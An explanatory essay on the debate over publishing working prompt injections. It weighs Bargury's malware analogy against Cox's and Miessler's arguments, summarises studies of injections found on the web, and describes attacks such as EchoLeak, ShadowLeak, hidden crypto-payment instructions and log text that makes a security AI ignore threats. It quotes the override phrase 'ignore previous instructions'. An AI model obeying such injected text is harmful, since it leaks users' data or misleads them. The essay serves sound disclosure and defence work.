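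In Cursor's case, GitHub may still be able to find some evidence of whether attackers learned from Mindgard's post. The attack needs a file named git.exe in a repository's main folder, where one rarely belongs, and public repositories usually keep a dated history of their files. GitHub could count how many such files people added before and after 14 July and check which were malicious. A sharp rise in malicious files after that date would suggest that they did, though the count would miss private repositories and any that attackers had deleted.

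## The case for and against publishing prompt injections

Most researchers who keep a flaw private are waiting for the vendor to fix it, but vendors may never fully fix prompt injection. They can close a particular route by which an assistant leaks data, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in the text it reads. For this reason, some security researchers think people should share successful injections openly, while others think nobody should publish a working one.

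### Bargury's argument

Michael Bargury, who disclosed the gaps in Copilot's audit log a year before Korman did, argued for publishing prompt injections in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* in April 2025. AI vendors had begun asking researchers to report successful injections privately, which implied that publishing one was irresponsible. Bargury thinks the security community accepted private reporting because it was used to doing this for ordinary software, where vendors can fix the flaws.

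Bargury argues that blocking one prompt does little to protect users, because somebody will find another that works, often on the same day. Calling the injection "fixed" makes matters worse, because customers relax while attackers can still take over the agent. An attacker who controls an agent can make it do anything it could do for its user, so every vendor has to trade power against risk, and its customers have to accept the result. Bargury wants customers to see successful injections so that they can judge whether an agent is worth the risk. Public scrutiny might also persuade vendors to hold back dangerous features.

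Bargury therefore compares injections to malware. An operating system that can run any program can also run harmful ones, so nobody reports each new virus privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Security companies share the virus, "or rather its hash" (a short code that identifies one exact file), as soon as possible. They add the hash to a list of files to block, but they don't claim to have fixed malware.

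Bargury would keep private reports for flaws in an agent's architecture. Vendors sometimes make a risky design choice without realising it, and a report gives them a chance to correct it.

AI companies largely accept that they cannot solve the general problem of prompt injection soon. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". The security writer Daniel Miessler asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the problem in 2025, and recalls in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025) that Altman thought a solution would take a fundamental advance in computer science.

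In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote publicly about the risk of prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. Bargury replied in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), agreeing that prompt injection is malware but arguing that more training won't help and that "giant lists of bad prompts won't help" either. This weakens one reason for sharing prompts, because if lists of them don't stop attacks, sharing them must help mainly by showing customers the danger.

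### Does the comparison with malware hold?

Defenders can use a hash to recognise a malicious file without giving anyone the means to run it. Prompts have no useful equivalent, because an attacker can change a prompt's hash by adding a comma. Defenders would have to share the wording itself, which anyone could then use in an attack.

Defenders might still recognise a prompt from a sample if attackers tend to reuse each other's phrases. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested this on the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", in 1.2 billion web addresses and in results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the matches, confirmed 15,387 injections, and grouped those that shared most of their words into 363 templates. Of these, 54 accounted for 95% of the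 injections. The most common, which tells an AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. One sample of each of the 54 templates would therefore have been enough to recognise nearly all the other injections.

This makes recognition look easier than it is, because the search could find only injections that used familiar phrases. The EchoLeak email was worded as instructions to a human and never mentioned AI, so a search like this could easily have missed it. Even among the injections Khodayari and colleagues found, 144 templates appeared only once, so seeing one of these would not have helped anyone catch another.

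Searching for known phrases also produces many false alarms. About half of the 31,206 matches were not injections, and many of those were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. In a web scan that Google published in April 2026, most of the initial matches were also harmless material, such as research papers and educational posts.

Bargury is probably too pessimistic about training models to resist prompt injections, since attackers' success rates have fallen as companies have done it. Ravia complained that people who build filters have few good collections of real injections to learn from. Sharing samples would help, but vendors could do that privately.

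How customers can use a published sample depends on where they can put a defence. An antivirus company can update a program on its customers' computers, but nobody outside Microsoft can install a filter inside Copilot. Customers can still screen emails before Copilot reads them. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes advice from the email security company Barracuda to remove hidden text and invisible characters first. This works against many injections without anyone needing to know their wording, but an injection in visible text that looks like an ordinary request would still get through.

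Security writers disagree about how useful an imperfect filter is. Miessler thinks stopping 50% to 90% of attacks significantly reduces risk. Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data. They may have different attackers in mind. If a filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each new attempt, an attacker who writes 20 different versions has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. But someone who sends a known prompt unchanged to a thousand companies may fail every time, because a filter that recognises the prompt will block every copy.

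Shared samples are most useful for catching copied prompts, so the value of publishing a prompt depends on who wrote it. If criminals are already using it, they learn nothing new when it is published, and everyone else can recognise it more easily. But publishing a prompt that only a researcher has creates the copies that filters then have to catch. The malware that security companies share comes mostly from real attacks, so Bargury's comparison fits prompts captured from attackers better than a researcher's new prompt, which is more like a new exploit.

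Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also treats these attacks as malware, calling them "promptware", but divides them into seven stages. The first is initial access, and later stages include persistence (staying in the system) and lateral movement (spreading to others). This division suggests sharing what an attack does instead of how it is worded. A warning that an email tries to write instructions into an assistant's memory would still be useful after the attacker rephrased the email.

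### The case against publishing working prompts

Disesdi Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, argued against publication in November 2025. Cox was criticising AI red teams, which test clients' systems by attacking them, for posting libraries of their prompts online. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes much of the argument and replies to it. ("OPSEC" is operational security, or keeping useful information from an adversary.)

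Cox agrees with Bargury that injections have no patch, and says that blocking even 50,000 prompts would leave a nearly infinite number of variations. But Cox concludes that publishing injections makes everyone less safe. Attackers gain little from reading about an ordinary flaw once users have patched it, but they can automatically vary a published injection until some version gets past the defences.

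Miessler thinks this overestimates how much attackers learn. Capable attackers already know how to generate and combine prompts automatically, and better AI models keep making this easier. Miessler compares prompt libraries to Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits that security testers use, and says it once drew the same objection. Miessler also had an AI system research whether such tools help defenders more than attackers. Miessler describes the results as mixed but leaning towards defenders, which is weak evidence.

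The history of hacking tools gives some support to both sides. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* says that Mimikatz, a tool for extracting Windows passwords, became standard in state-backed hacking almost immediately after its release. It also says that open publication helped junior staff learn and gave defenders a fair chance of understanding what they faced.

Miessler's reply is about skilled attackers, but unskilled ones may gain more from a published prompt because they can copy and send it without writing any code. The final version of Radware's ShadowLeak email worked every time in the company's tests, so before OpenAI fixed the flaw, anyone who had the email could have tried it on people who let ChatGPT's research agent read their mail. Customers of a hosted product also tend to run the same version, so a prompt that works against one customer may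 work against most. Many could protect themselves only by disconnecting their mailbox or giving up the product.

A private report can also lead to a real fix. Thacker (2025) estimates in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time, the actual flaw is what an application lets the model do after an injection. For example, if an injection can make an assistant forward someone's mail to an attacker, the vendor can require the user to approve outgoing messages. Thacker is an experienced bug hunter but did not measure the 95% figure.

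For the other 5%, Thacker gives the example of an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker can put text in the logs that causes the system to ignore a real threat. The vendor can't fix this by closing off a route for the attack, because the product's purpose is to judge which log entries are threats. A person could check every log, but then the company would not need the AI.

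Miessler replied that a weakness nobody can patch is still a vulnerability. The Pope, for instance, has to walk among crowds as part of his job, but it is still dangerous. Miessler worries that if engineers accept prompt injection as background risk, they will stop looking for designs that avoid it. This is a good reason to keep the word "vulnerability", but when to publish depends more on whether the vendor can change something before publication.

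In the most serious attacks, the prompt is hard to separate from the flaw that can be fixed. Publishing EchoLeak's full email would also have revealed the gaps in Microsoft's link filter and list of trusted domains, so even by Bargury's rule, Aim was right to report those gaps privately. The rule supports immediate publication mainly for prompts that get past a filter only by rewording. The CVE rules also distinguish such prompts from specific flaws.

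### Injections in real attacks

The harm from publication also depends on whether attackers use these methods. On the public web, injections are rare and mostly crude. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 124,000 in their main sample, an October 2025 web crawl. Across all their sources, roughly 4,100 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing copyrighted or personal material, 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's instructions.

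Few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

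Google's scan found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute numbers. It also did not see many advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025. This is the most direct evidence on whether publishing prompts helps attackers, and it suggests that publication had not helped them on a large scale by early 2026. But the scan covered web pages, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email. It also began with a search for well-known phrases, so it could have missed subtler prompts.

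Later reports describe more serious attempts. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). In October, Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both a person and their AI assistant. Each email had a malicious attachment for the person to open. If the person overlooked the email, hidden instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and its account of what the emails could do does not show that any assistant obeyed them.

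Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums are also developing and advertising tools for these attacks, with techniques such as hiding injections in calendar invitations. This partly supports Miessler, because attackers who can buy a tool have less need for a researcher's prompt. But sellers can also add published prompts to their tools, and unskilled buyers would then get those prompts faster.

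### What to publish

Researchers can publish some details of an injection and withhold the rest. The table lists five kinds of detail they might reveal, with examples from earlier cases.

| Information | Example | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | An outside email can make Copilot leak data | Customers can limit what the assistant reads | Small, mainly a hint about where to look |
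| Design weakness | A trusted Microsoft service will contact any server | Other vendors can check their own products | Large until the vendor closes the route |
| Technique | Address the instructions to a human reader | Testers and filter makers can prepare for it | Moderate, since they still have to write the prompt |
| Working prompt | The full text of the email | Others can reproduce the attack and test the fix | Largest, because they can use it at once |
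| Success rate | Attacks succeed 3.77% of the time | Customers can judge the risk | Small |

Some of the arguments above are about different rows of this table. Cox objects to publishing working prompts. Miessler replies that testers share techniques but keep the prompts that worked on clients private. Cox's objection mostly doesn't apply to that practice, but the two disagree about public prompt libraries. Bargury and the vendors both want design weaknesses reported privately, and they mainly disagree about prompts that don't depend on such a weakness.

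Researchers who study these attacks often publish the technique or the success rate but withhold the prompt. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well models follow their safety rules in long conversations, names the types of jailbreak that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but leaves out the exact wording. Its author did not notify the vendors, because these methods were already widely known. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests injections that take effect only after a trigger. It gives overall success rates but withholds details of the attacks on particular products until every affected vendor has had time to respond. Both papers offer some of the withheld material to other researchers on request.

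Researchers who withhold their prompts have not necessarily thought harder about the risks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, half of which released their code or prompts. Of the papers that released them, 70% acknowledged that attackers could misuse the work, compared with 44% of the rest. The papers that released material were also more likely to give defenders advice or take other precautions (41% compared with 26%), though the difference is only four papers.

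*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI tests, recommends asking whether a publication only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. It also recommends considering how severe the weakness is, whether the attack works on other systems and whether developers can patch it. These questions were written for jailbreaks but also apply to prompt injections. The paper treats an unpatchable weakness as a reason for more caution, which is closer to Cox's view than to Bargury's.

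Customers can make most of the choices Bargury cares about without the working prompt. An administrator deciding whether Copilot should read outside email needs to know that such an email can steal data, and how often the attack succeeds. A video could provide the vivid example Bargury wants. But if a vendor denies the problem, as Slack did at first, outsiders cannot verify the attack from a video. In that case, the researcher could give the prompt to an independent tester, who would confirm the attack publicly without releasing the prompt.

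### Proposals for wider sharing

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar process called coordinated flaw disclosure. Each vendor would publish a detailed model card, a document that explains what its system is for and which weaknesses the vendor doesn't expect to fix within a year. A researcher could then report behaviour that contradicts the card, with examples. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel with access to the vendor's confidential data. The vendor would add accepted examples to an automated test and rerun it on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

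A vendor could exclude all reports of prompt injection by listing it as a known weakness. But it would have to admit the weakness publicly, which would give customers some of the information Bargury wants them to have.

Participants tried this process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, using model cards, a reporting platform and a panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed the process was feasible. The event did not test whether companies would accept a panel's decisions about their commercial products. Vendors would do most of the work and so bear most of the costs, but someone would also have to pay the panel. The main objection is that vendors have little reason to give up the final decision, and a panel they funded might not stay independent.

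After studying existing reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to save researchers from filling out a different form for every company. Researchers first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (FLARE-AI directs those reports to the proper authorities). Their answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI produces the report in a standard format that other software can read.

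The researcher can download this report or send it to any of dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests which organisations to notify. It doesn't store reports centrally, because a central store would be an attractive target for attackers.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI by having security researchers file reports about real flaws they had already found. The team then fixed problems the researchers pointed out, such as ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

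Researchers at several universities and the AI company Hugging Face led the work. The software is open source, but each recipient still has to pay its own staff to deal with the reports. The main objection is that each additional recipient could leak an attack before the flaw is fixed. A researcher can limit this risk by sending the full prompt only to vendors whose products it affects.

Several vendors often need the same warning. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors, so whoever finds an attack usually has to contact each company. Guan reported Comment and Control to three vendors over almost four months. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could contact the vendors for the researcher, as it does for ordinary software.

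A researcher who notifies every affected vendor has to decide how long to wait for the slowest. If five vendors each had an independent 80% chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, all five would finish in time only about a third of the time. Waiting for all of them would often leave the faster companies' customers uninformed for no benefit to those customers, while publishing on a fixed date would often expose the slower companies' customers to attack. A reasonable compromise would be to announce on the fixed date that the flaw exists and publish the prompt later.

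Companies can also share more about the security flaws they use AI to find. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 large companies and organisations access to its Mythos model to look for such flaws. Partners initially had to keep their findings within the programme, but Quartz reports that Anthropic changed the terms in May. They may now tell regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public about their findings, and share tools and code, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms, which still require them to allow time for patches and leave out details that attackers could use.

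Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Critics had argued that the old rules put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The new rules don't require partners to share findings, so they help those organisations only if partners choose to. Anthropic runs the programme, but a partner that wants to warn others has to use its own staff time. Some partners already share findings, and banks with access to Mythos have passed theirs on to smaller banks without it.

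Glasswing mainly concerns flaws in ordinary software, but the argument for changing its rules also applies to prompt injection. US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Bug bounties that forbid researchers from discussing even rejected reports impose that kind of restriction.
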